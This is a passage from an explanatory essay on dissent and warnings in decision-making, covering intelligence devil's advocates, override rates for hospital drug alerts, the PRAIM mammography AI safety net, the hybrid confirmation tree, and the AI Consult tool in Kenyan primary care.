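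George Carver, who oversaw the officers responsible for national estimates, added that majorities are sometimes wrong but that it would be rash to assume they always are. Richard Shryock, who had led the inquiry into the 1973 failure, wanted the advocate to have a narrower role, helping analysts notice what they had overlooked rather than sending dissenting papers to policymakers. He thought the advocate should be someone who did not share the analysts' preconceptions or read all the current intelligence.

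In February 1975 Graham's successor, General Samuel Wilson, proposed a compromise. A senior officer would argue the contrary case only for papers that were unusually important or clearly controversial, or that would do serious damage if wrong. The staff had already noticed that managers most readily accepted the options least likely to have any effect. There is no known record that Colby acted on the proposal, and it failed before anyone could learn whether a permanent advocate improved estimates. The CIA created a comparable unit, the Red Cell, only in 2001, on the orders of its director, George Tenet, two days after the attacks of 11 September.

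### Assigned and sincere dissent

The managers' complaint about acting is also a common explanation of what went wrong in Israel. According to this explanation, readers discount a paper because its author had to disagree with them regardless of the evidence. Red Teams' *The Devil's Advocate in Intelligence* reproduces a summary by the Israeli scholar Eyal Pascovich, who notes that the contrary assessment is sometimes artificial.

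Discounting an assigned critic's warnings can be rational. Suppose commanders put the chance of a major attack in the coming month at 2%. An assigned critic warns before 90% of attacks, but also in 60% of other months. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so his warning alone should raise the chance only to about 3%. An analyst with no such assignment warns before just 30% of attacks, but in only 3% of other months. Her ratio is 10, so her warning should raise the chance to about 17%. Readers therefore learn little from the fact that an assigned critic disagrees, but they still need to judge his reasons.

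Being assigned to dissent was probably not the main problem in 2023, because people who dissented without an assignment fared no better. According to press reports, a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, Aman's signals intelligence unit, warned in July 2023 that a Hamas exercise closely matched an invasion plan the army had already obtained. She repeated the warning over the following months, and her superiors called the plan "totally imaginative". Sincere dissenters had also failed to persuade Aman in 1973, before it had a unit whose routine objections could have devalued theirs.

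Rank and politics may matter more. Roll observes that in 2023, unlike in 1973, no senior figure had spent months promoting a different view. Stein, in *Bringing Politics Back In*, argues that Netanyahu discounted warnings of war that conflicted with his political priorities, and had no incentive to question the belief that Hamas was deterred, because that belief suited his coalition. Netanyahu also let it be known that he expected detailed evidence for any future warning of war, which an argument about Hamas's motives could hardly provide. Bar-Joseph, in *בין שני כישלונות* ("Between Two Failures"), adds that the 2023 failure was largely a failure to collect intelligence. A devil's advocate can only reinterpret evidence that the agencies have gathered.

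Laboratory research gives some support to the complaint about artificial dissent. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared a person who really held a minority view with three versions of an assigned advocate, which differed in what the group knew of the advocate's own opinion. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better ideas than any of them. In a companion experiment, *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (Nemeth, Connell and colleagues, 2001), facing an assigned advocate led people to think of further support for their original position, which may explain the difference.

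Assigned dissent can still be better than none. Schwenk's meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990), found that people made better decisions when they received an expert's advice with a critique of it than when they received the advice alone. This is compatible with Nemeth's results, because Nemeth compared assigned criticism with sincere criticism, while Schwenk compared it with no criticism.

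Sincerity does not guarantee quality, however. In 1976 the US government let three outside teams compete with its own analysts in assessing Soviet weapons and intentions. Two worked constructively. The third, led by the historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet objectives and wrote a long polemic against the analysts, which someone soon leaked.

### Language models in the role

A language model can produce objections at little cost and has no career that dissent could harm. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested language models of the time as devil's advocates. Groups made decisions with a recommendation from one AI system while a language model objected either to that recommendation or to the group's majority opinion. The researchers found some evidence that objections to the recommendation helped groups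 rely on the AI more appropriately. Groups rated an advocate that could converse with them as more collaborative and of higher quality than one that could not, but these ratings do not show that it improved their decisions.

Rank seems to have mattered in Israel, and Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*. They had 12 groups, each with three senior members and one junior, make decisions with and without counterarguments from a language model. Participants were more satisfied with the discussion and its outcome when the model took part, and the junior members benefited most. The experiment measured how safe people felt speaking up and how satisfied they were, so it cannot show whether the groups changed their minds when they were wrong.

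A model told to object every time has the same weakness as the assigned critic in the example above, because its disagreement carries almost no information. A model that objects only when its own analysis of the evidence supports a different conclusion would give users more reason to listen, provided they knew how often its objections had proved correct. It could also look for sincere dissent within an organisation. Amos Malka, a former head of Aman, has argued that the signals officer's warnings never reached the top of military intelligence or the government. A system that passed on those warnings with the evidence would have given senior officials something more specific to assess than the unit's general case against the consensus.

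## Drug-safety alerts in hospital records

Hospital prescribing software checks each medication order against the patient's record and warns the doctor when the two conflict. The warning is disconfirming evidence for a doctor who has just decided that the drug is suitable. But warnings are so frequent that doctors have little reason to pay attention to them. Doctors dismiss most of them, and are often right to do so.

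### How an alert fires

Most of these systems follow fixed rules. Suppose a doctor orders ibuprofen for a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The program looks up the two drugs in a database, finds that the combination raises the risk of bleeding, and displays an alert before the order goes through. The doctor can cancel the order, change it or continue. Continuing is called an override, and the override rate is the share of alerts that doctors override. Other rules compare the order with the patient's allergies, age, kidney function or existing prescriptions. A rule can use only what someone has entered in the record, so the warfarin alert appears even if the patient has just told the doctor she no longer takes the drug.

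An interruptive alert, usually a pop-up window, blocks the doctor's work until they respond. A passive alert is an icon or flag the doctor can choose to open. In a tiered system, designers grade alerts by risk and may reserve pop-ups for the highest grade. Some systems also have "hard stops", which are very difficult to override. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, note that hard stops have sometimes kept patients from getting potentially life-saving treatment in time, so hospitals can't solve the problem by forcing doctors to comply.

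### How often doctors override, and how often they are right

In a large study of outpatient prescribing, about 2 million medication orders set off 157,483 alerts, and prescribers overrode 82,889 of them, or 52.6%. Reviewers checked the patients' charts for 600 alert overrides and judged about half of them appropriate. That average hides a very large difference between alerts about allergies and alerts about drugs or doses that are unsuitable for someone with poor kidney function:

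| For every 100 alerts about | Appropriate overrides | Inappropriate overrides | No override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies | 71 | 6 | 23 |
| Kidney function | 9 | 69 | 22 |

The split between appropriate and inappropriate overrides is approximate because it applies the reviewers' findings from a small sample to all alerts of each kind. But an administrator who saw only the override rates, 77% and 78%, would think the two kinds of alert were equally dispensable.

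Override rates in other settings are often higher. Becker's Hospital Review's *73% of medication-related EHR alerts are overridden* describes a study at a 793-bed teaching hospital, where about 60% of all overrides were appropriate, but only 2.2% of overrides of kidney alerts were. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts and estimated an average override rate of 79.8%. Estimates of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, and only five of the studies looked at what happened to patients. The highest recent figure is from *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, which reports that prescribers overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023.

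A high override rate does not prove that a doctor is careless. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts by the 62 primary care clinicians who overrode most often. About 68% of the overrides were appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure and heart damage.

### Why overriding can be reasonable

Suppose doctors enter 1,000 orders, 10 of which would harm the patient. An alert catches 90% of the harmful orders and misfires on 10% of the safe ones, so it fires on 9 harmful orders and 99 safe ones. Its positive predictive value, the chance that an alert is correct once it has fired, is therefore 9 in 108, or about 8%. In terms of Bayes' rule, the alert is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 9, but harmful orders are so rare that it raises the odds of harm only from 1:99 to 1:11.

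A doctor who overrides all 108 alerts without reading them is right 99 times. Reviewers would call 92% of those overrides appropriate, the same share as for allergy alerts in the outpatient study, yet all nine harmful orders would go through. So even the share of overrides judged appropriate is a poor measure of whether doctors can tell good alerts from bad ones, which appropriate reliance requires.

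Whether an 8% chance of harm deserves attention depends on how serious the harm is. If each check takes half a minute, checking all 108 alerts takes 54 minutes, or six minutes for each harmful order caught. That time is well spent if the harm is a serious bleed, but not if it is mild itching. Reducing false alarms would make checking much more worthwhile. If the alert misfired on only 1% of safe orders, almost half of its warnings would be correct, whereas catching every harmful order would raise that share only from 8% to 9%.

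### Defining and measuring alert fatigue

Alert fatigue occurs when people respond less to warnings because they receive too many, or too many useless ones. Researchers often infer it from override rates, which also count justified dismissals. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave a working definition of alert fatigue. That review used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Only three of the 22 reported whether overrides were appropriate.

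Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. Nobody has yet validated this measure, but it separates fatigue from justified scepticism. They also suggest that fatigue should produce similar override rates for every kind of alert. If doctors instead misjudge one kind, making its severity clearer may help more than reducing the number of alerts.

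The 2023 allergy alerts fit the pattern expected from alert fatigue. Prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts about life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of those about milder ones, so severity made almost no difference. Each patient triggered 11 alerts on average. But some prescribers may have known that the patient had since taken the drug safely, which override rates alone can't rule out.

The override rate is hard to measure. Hussain and colleagues found three studies that measured acceptance in two ways. Acceptance rates were 18%, 26% and 40% when the studies counted only clicks in the pop-up, and 47%, 41% and 66% when they also searched the chart for later changes. The first method misses doctors who dismiss an alert and then lower the dose. The second includes changes that doctors would have made without the alert. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, many physicians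 who had apparently complied with an alert later entered the same prescription again, so apparent compliance can also overstate acceptance.

Interviews give a better idea of what happens before a doctor dismisses an alert. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some failed to notice alerts at all. Others recognized an alert by its title or layout and cancelled it without reading the rest, which they often found efficient rather than tiring. Alerts that took a lot of effort to understand did tire them, and some doctors eventually dismissed these quickly to save the effort. The speed of a dismissal is therefore hard to interpret, because a quick one might follow a useful reminder and a slow one might mean only that the doctor was confused.

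The interviews also suggest causes that redesigning the pop-up would not remove. New doctors watched colleagues click through alerts and learned that this was normal. Some had little authority over the order they were entering. One said, "someone's told you to chart that med, so you just do it". In such cases the alert never reaches the senior doctor whose belief it contradicts.

### Redesigning the alerts

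Hussain and colleagues compared alert designs across 22 studies that had checked charts for changes. Prescribers accepted 39% of the advice delivered in pop-ups and 62% of the advice delivered in other ways. Most of the pop-up systems used at least one common refinement, such as tiering, a required reason for overriding, or a shortcut button that made the suggested change, but none of these appeared to raise acceptance. The only alternative that appeared to raise it was tailoring alerts to roles, mainly by sending certain alerts to pharmacists, who then advised the prescriber.

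Only four of the 22 studies tested alerts sent to pharmacists, and comparisons between different hospitals can't establish that sending them to pharmacists caused the higher acceptance. If it did, doctors may respond better to a colleague than to a window that blocks their screen, or pharmacists may have discarded the irrelevant alerts first, so that doctors accepted more advice because it was better. Pharmacists can also override alerts out of habit. According to *Evaluation of Overridden Drug Utilization Review (DUR) Alerts*, pharmacists wrote an explanation for only 1.2% of the drug-interaction alerts they overrode, although all those they explained were severe.

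The evidence on tiering is mixed. Chen, Chokshi and colleagues (2020), in *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm*, cite a severity ranking that raised the acceptance rate by 50% even as the number of alerts grew by 60%. Tiering tells doctors which alerts would matter most if correct, but this doesn't help if the high-tier alerts are also usually wrong. One of Newton's junior doctors said he stopped noticing a pop-up, whatever its colour, after it had appeared 20 times in a day. This is a concern for any graded design, including the traffic-light alerts that a language model writes for clinics in Kenya.

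Requiring a reason can at least make a doctor read the message, and some of the junior doctors approved of it for important alerts. But the reasons are often poor evidence of what doctors did. "Will monitor" was among the most common reasons in the studies O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, and a study cited by Hussain and colleagues found signs of monitoring in only 36% of the cases where prescribers had promised it. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues found in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* that many reasons described the alert as inaccurate, and a hospital could use such complaints to find faulty rules. Other reasons left the matter to a colleague, who often could not see the reason.

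Shortcuts make it easier for doctors to act on an alert they agree with. They can also make the alert look more persuasive than it is. If a pop-up includes a button for lowering the dose, a change the doctor would otherwise have made later is counted as acceptance of the alert.

### Replacing and retiring alerts

A hospital network in Rochester, New York, had more success when it replaced an interruptive alert that told staff to order infection precautions for patients with possible COVID symptoms. The alert fired about 8,200 times a week. *Addressing Alert Fatigue by Replacing a Burdensome Interruptive Alert* describes how the network changed it in stages. At the start, 23% of admitted patients with symptoms had the right precautions. The network first changed the alert to require two symptoms instead of one. Alerts became less frequent, but the share of patients with precautions fell to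 14%. Staff did not follow the remaining alerts often enough to make up for the ones removed.

For emergency and inpatient care, the network then removed the pop-up. When a doctor ordered a COVID test for a patient with symptoms, the software added the precautions to the same order. The share of patients with precautions rose to 61%, and the alert, which remained in some clinics, fired only about 1,450 times a week. The study had no control group, and the pandemic was changing at the same time. The new design made precautions the default when the doctor was already thinking about COVID, so doctors no longer had to notice a warning and change what they were doing. A default is useful when the right action is nearly always the same, but it does not help a doctor weigh evidence against a particular prescription.

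Passive cues have worked for some types of orders but not others. After one emergency department added a visual cue to its ordering screen, unintentional duplicate laboratory tests fell by 49% and duplicate scans fell by 40%, but duplicate medications did not change significantly.

Some alerts are broken, and a hospital can repair or retire them without losing any protection. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that fired when doctors began reviewing a patient's home medications before the pharmacist had finished. It is harder to retire an alert that is sometimes right. Hussain and colleagues note that safety concerns and pressure from patient-safety groups often make it difficult to justify switching alerts off.

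### Showing only the alerts that users will accept

Machine learning can hide individual alerts without retiring the rule that produces them. A model trained on past responses to alerts predicts how likely a user is to accept a new one, and hides it if that chance is low. Baron, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Use of machine learning to predict clinical decision support compliance*, built such a model from 60,399 alerts about duplicate laboratory tests at eight hospitals. Given one accepted and one rejected alert, it ranked the accepted one higher about 82% of the time. They estimated that it could have hidden over 1,900 alerts while allowing fewer than 200 extra duplicate tests. AHRQ PSNet's *The potential for leveraging machine learning to filter medication alerts* reports an estimated 54% reduction in drug alerts at one medical centre.

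Chen and colleagues tested a filter on live reminders to offer the shingles vaccine. The filter's model relied heavily on each clinician's past response rate, which ranged from 0% to 92%. For six weeks they switched the filter on and off in alternate weeks. It hid 44% of the reminders, and clinicians ordered 326 vaccinations a week with the filter on and 331 with it off, a difference that could easily be chance. But a trial this short could have missed a modest drop in vaccinations, and nobody could observe how clinicians would have responded to the hidden reminders.

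Predicting whether doctors will accept an alert is useful when they reject alerts because the alerts are wrong. Baron and colleagues found that doctors were less likely to cancel a duplicate test if the patient's previous result was abnormal, which is often a good reason to test again. But doctors also wrongly reject valid alerts, and the clicks used to train a filter don't show which rejections were justified. In the outpatient study, a filter based only on the type of alert would have hidden kidney alerts slightly sooner than allergy alerts, although inappropriate overrides were about eleven times as common among kidney alerts.

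The filter is most likely to hide alerts that contradict an established practice. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports responses to 2,361 alerts about painkillers that some patients process slowly for genetic reasons. Clinicians accepted 96% of the alerts when the patient had no recorded history of using such painkillers, but only 40% when the patient did. They may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug before would do so again, or been reluctant to admit that an old prescription was unwise. Either way, a filter based on acceptance would keep the alerts about new prescriptions, where clinicians hardly needed persuading, and hide many of those about existing ones.

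A defender of the filter could reply that hiding an alert costs nothing if the doctor would have overridden it anyway. This is nearly true for an alert with no chance of success, but a low chance is still worth something when the harm is serious. A better rule would estimate the value of each alert:

value = chance the alert is right × harm avoided × chance the user acts on it when it is right − cost of interrupting

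Suppose an alert about a duplicate test is right 40% of the time, persuades doctors in 60% of those cases, and avoids one unit of harm when it does. Leaving out the burden of interrupting doctors, each alert is worth 0.4 × 0.6 × 1, or 0.24 units. An alert about a kidney dose is right 30% of the time and persuades doctors in only 10% of those cases, but avoids 50 units of harm when it does, so it is worth 0.3 × 0.1 × 50, or 1.5 units, about six times as much. A filter based on acceptance would keep the first alert and hide the second. The second alert's low rate of persuasion is a reason to present it differently, perhaps through a pharmacist. Hiding it would also remove the evidence that doctors were getting these doses wrong.

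### Choosing alerts by correctness and harm

Other systems try to predict whether the order itself is a mistake. MedAware, a commercial program, flags unusual prescriptions, such as those with an outlying dose or a drug that does not match the patient's diagnosis. In a study described by Medical Xpress (2020), reviewers checked 300 of its alerts against patients' charts and judged 79.7% clinically valid. The hospital's existing system would not have generated 68.2% of the program's alerts. A medical technology company paid for the study, and its estimates of the harm prevented assumed that doctors would act on the alerts. A program that looks for unusual prescriptions may miss mistakes that most doctors make, because those look normal.

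Results from live use are encouraging but hard to interpret. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* reports a test of MedGuard, a similar program, on 438,596 prescriptions. MedGuard displayed alerts for 2.3% of them, and doctors accepted 57% of its recommendations. In some of those cases, doctors added a missing diagnosis to the record and left the prescription unchanged, so the 57% figure overstates how often they reconsidered a treatment. The study also had no comparison group.

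Predicting which alerts users will accept can still help if people check the predictions before changing the alert rules. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, researchers used a model to find when users tended to reject alerts, such as breast cancer screening reminders for patients in hospice care. The model produced 1,727 suggestions for changing the rules. According to the center's *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024), 76 of these matched changes that staff later made themselves, and another 20 agreed with best practice, based on interviews with clinicians. Those 96 changes would have removed 9.3% of nearly 3 million alerts. The clinicians' input was essential because a rejected reminder for a hospice patient and a rejected warning about a kidney dose can look the same in the data.

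If a filter succeeded in showing mostly correct alerts, users would become more prone to accepting wrong alerts than to dismissing correct ones. Newton and colleagues warn that busy doctors might accept highly accurate AI alerts as automatically as they now reject inaccurate ones. Hospitals could check for this by having reviewers examine a random sample of accepted alerts, and the same review could include alerts the filter had hidden. The alert software could also wait until clinicians have reached their own conclusions before showing any alerts, as some mammography software does.

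## A mammography system that speaks only when it disagrees

Vara MG, a program that radiologists in Germany use to read mammograms, shows its warnings only after the radiologist has reached a conclusion. If the radiologist calls an examination normal and the AI rates it highly suspicious, the program shows an alert and prompts the radiologist to look again. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), known as the PRAIM study, reports how this worked for hundreds of thousands of women.

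### How the safety net works

Germany's screening programme is for women aged 50 to 69 without symptoms. Two radiologists read each woman's images independently. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests.

The program has two features, each with its own AI model. One tags examinations that look clearly normal, about 60% of the total, and radiologists can see these tags in their worklist before they open the images. The other, called the safety net, picks out the most suspicious 1.5%. It alerts radiologists only if they call one of these examinations normal. It then marks the suspicious region, and the radiologist can change the assessment or keep it. The program gives no assessment of the remaining examinations.

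The first reading is not fully independent of the AI, because the radiologist can infer from a missing "normal" tag that the examination is among the less reassuring 40%. But the radiologist has to search the images without knowing where the AI would look, or whether it found anything in particular. The safety net also never confirms a suspicion, so it can't boost radiologists' confidence the way the machine in the diagnosis experiment did when it agreed with participants.

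### What happened to the alerts

PRAIM covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. For 260,739 of them, at least one of the two radiologists used the AI software. The table shows the safety net's results for this group.

| | Examinations | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| AI group | 260,739 | |
| Suspicious enough for the safety net | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Alert shown | 2,233 | 56% |
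| Alert accepted | 1,077 | 48% |
| Woman recalled | 541 | 50% |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 | 38% |

Alerts appeared in fewer than 1 in 100 examinations. 9% of the alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, while radiologists found cancer in 0.6% of all examinations in the AI group. Accepting an alert only meant that the radiologist no longer considered the images normal, and the consensus conference then dismissed half of these cases. Of the 541 women recalled, 337 were not diagnosed with cancer. The other 38% were, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group.

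Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This may be slightly too strong, because a second radiologist also read each case and could have sent some of them to the conference anyway.

Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, an override rate of 52%, and nobody knows how many of those rejections were correct. Women whose images both radiologists consider normal don't have further tests, so a missed cancer would be found only through later symptoms or at the next screening. If 1% of the rejected alerts were correct, radiologists missed about 12 cancers and acted on 94% of those the system flagged; if 10% were, they missed about 116 and acted on 64%. Eisemann and colleagues planned to check the rejected alerts after two to three years of follow-up, but they do not appear to have published any results.

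### Advice that comes before the reading

Unlike the safety-net warning, the "normal" tag appears before radiologists read the examination. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations, 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor a warning, and 99 seconds on safety-net examinations. Some of this difference makes sense, because tagged images are easier to read, while safety-net images are harder and often get a second look. The study did not measure reading times in the control group, so it can't show how much the tag itself sped up reading.

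Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag "may exploit automation bias" to prevent needless recalls. The same bias could make radiologists overlook cancers. A rough comparison is possible because the AI also assessed images in the control group, where radiologists used other software and did not see its results. Radiologists found cancer in 20 of 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group, or 1.3 per 10,000, and in 25 of 107,164 in the control group, or 2.3 per 10,000. However, they sent almost the same share of tagged examinations to the consensus conference, 5.2% in the AI group and 5.1% in the control group, so they were not simply accepting the tag. The cancer counts are small, and radiologists who noticed something in a tagged examination may have switched to other software to report it, which would have moved the case into the control group.

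Vara, the company that makes the program, received European certification in September 2026 for a mode in which the AI reports clearly normal examinations without a radiologist reading them. Constantin (2026) points out in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that PRAIM tested a different mode. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read the examinations the AI tagged as normal in PRAIM, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower. But nobody could have contradicted the AI about the 20 cancers that radiologists found in those examinations. Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt the new mode immediately.

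### Overall results and their limits

After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were about the same, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. The safety net could account for most of the extra cancers, since its 204 diagnoses among 260,739 women come to about 0.8 per 1,000.

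More than half of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which may never become dangerous. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while that of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Some women may therefore have been treated for a condition that would never have harmed them.

The adjustment matters because the study did not assign examinations at random. Radiologists chose when to use the AI software, and some used it for the examinations tagged as normal and then switched to other software for the rest. Before adjustment, the AI group had 44.5 recalls per 1,000 women and the control group had 38.4. After adjustment, the AI group's rate was slightly lower than the control group's. When Eisemann and colleagues learned about the switching, they had to change their planned analysis to adjust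 for who had read each examination and whether the AI had tagged it as normal. Several checks supported the new method, but they cannot rule out every other difference between the groups.

Vara also funded the study and helped design it, interpret the data and write the paper. Three authors were Vara employees with stock options, and five others were radiologists who took part in the study as Vara's customers.

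A randomised trial in Sweden, MASAI, provides stronger evidence that AI can help with screening. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists in the trial of 105,915 women found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.0 without it. MASAI also tracked cancers that appeared between screenings, which PRAIM did not. These were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it, according to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026). But MASAI used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each examination, so it did not test a safety net.

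Neither study shows that holding the advice back is better. That would require comparing the safety net with a version that marks the same suspicious regions from the start. PRAIM's radiologists may have benefited from the AI's information no matter when they received it.

### Committing to an answer first

Other researchers have studied the timing of advice more directly. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision so that the person thinks it through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and requiring doctors to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

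*To trust or to think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied cognitive forcing functions to AI advice. In one design, people made their own decision before they saw the AI's recommendation, and could then revise it. Forcing functions reduced over-reliance on the AI more than explanations of its advice did. But people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, which is a problem when using the tool is optional.

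Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. They were least effective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most. *Who Does What?* notes that in some studies forcing functions may even have worsened automation bias.

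Appropriate reliance also requires accepting good advice, so reducing over-reliance is only half of it. Someone who has committed to an answer may defend it against good advice as well as bad. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this from ten existing datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and judging whether news headlines were true. People adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it correctly contradicted their own judgment, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it wrongly contradicted them.

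These figures cannot show that committing first caused the stubbornness, because Berger and colleagues did not compare different orders of answering and seeing the advice. In three of the datasets, people gave an answer just before they saw the advice. In three others, they had judged the same cases in an earlier phase or session. In the rest, different people judged with and without advice, so the researchers had to estimate how often people changed their minds.

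### Sending disagreements to someone else

Berger and colleagues propose a procedure that does not ask people to evaluate advice that contradicts them. They call it the hybrid confirmation tree, and for a question with two possible answers it works as follows:

1. A person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer.
2. The AI judges the case separately.
3. If they agree, their shared answer is final.
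4. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without AI advice, and that person's answer is final.

This is a majority vote in which a second person votes only to break a tie between the first person and the AI. Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The first person and the AI are both right in 56% of cases. In another 9.8%, the first person is right, the AI is wrong, and the second person sides with the first. In 16.8%, the first person is wrong, the AI is right, and the second person sides with the AI. The procedure is therefore right in 82.6% of cases, compared with 80% for the AI alone and 78.4% for a majority vote of three people.

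The benefit depends on the participants making different mistakes. If the second person always gave the same answer as the first, the procedure would be right 70% of the time, no better than one person alone. People and AI may well make different mistakes with mammograms. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, seven of the eight cancers missed by the AI appeared as masses, compared with seven of the 15 missed by at least one radiologist who read the images first. These numbers are too small to be conclusive.

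Berger and colleagues tested the procedure by combining over 41,000 existing human judgments from the ten datasets. In every dataset, it was more accurate than giving one person AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. It needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases. A separate paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), compared the procedure with a majority vote of three people in six datasets. The procedure was up to 10 points more accurate and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments.

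The improvement over AI advice came from how the two methods resolved disagreements:

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | One person with AI advice was right | The second person was right |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (21% of all cases) | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong (13% of all cases) | 80% | 47% |

At these rates, AI advice leads to about 17.5 right answers in the 34 disagreements among 100 typical cases, and the hybrid confirmation tree leads to 21. Adopting the AI's answer in every disagreement would also have given 21. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong, a gap of 18 points, compared with 14 points for people who received advice. The second person was therefore only slightly better at telling right AI answers from wrong ones, and most of the improvement came from siding with the AI more often. As in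 the car-price experiment, this helped because the AI was usually right, in this case 77% of the time.

The procedure also needs a competent second person. It was less accurate than AI advice with explanations in three of 16 comparisons. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so asking a second person to settle disagreements was little better than tossing a coin. In datasets where the researchers could rank people by skill, the procedure worked best when the second person was one of the most accurate, so a hospital might reserve this role for senior staff.

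Nobody involved knew that their judgment would break a tie. In a hospital, a doctor called in as the second person would know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed, and might guess which assessment came from which. A live trial would have to test whether knowing this affects the doctor's judgment.

In PRAIM, the radiologist who had just called the images normal also decided whether the alert was right. Screening sites could instead send each rejected alert to another radiologist, who would read the images without knowing about the disagreement. This would have added at most 1,156 readings in the AI group, where sites already held 32,341 consensus conferences. It would probably have led to more needless recalls, but it would also have given an early indication of how many rejected alerts were correct.

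## AI Consult in Kenyan primary care

Radiologists in the German study rejected about half of the AI's alerts, and nobody has established how many of those rejections were mistakes. More is known about AI Consult, a similar system at Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. AI Consult uses a language model to check clinicians' notes during a visit and warn them about possible errors. A panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,000 of its most serious warnings and considered most of the advice sound and most of the clinicians' responses to it unjustified.

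Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for about three years and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. These officers treat all kinds of complaints, often with no senior colleague to consult, so a reliable second opinion could be especially valuable to them.

### How the tool works

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the version that Penda introduced in January 2025. A check begins when a clinician fills in one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medication) and moves to another part of the record. The software sends OpenAI's GPT-4o the notes so far, without the patient's name, along with instructions that summarise relevant guidelines and give examples of problems that deserve each level of warning. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

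Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a critical concern and appears as a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing. After acknowledging it, the clinician can still leave the plan unchanged.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a clinician who had diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed signs of anaemia. AI Consult flagged the anaemia and recommended reconsidering the diagnosis, looking for a cause, considering iron tests and covering the anaemia in the treatment plan. The clinician then added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses.

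A rule-based drug alert could have done this only if someone had written a rule for that combination of findings. Penda had used rule-based reminders since 2019. They helped raise adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year but covered only some common conditions.

### From a button to a background check

The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Korom and colleagues report that clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found lower use in the system logs, rising from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. In interviews, some clinicians said they consulted the tool only for complex or unclear cases. A clinician who is confident and wrong has no reason to click the button, so on-demand advice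 tends not to reach the clinicians it would contradict.

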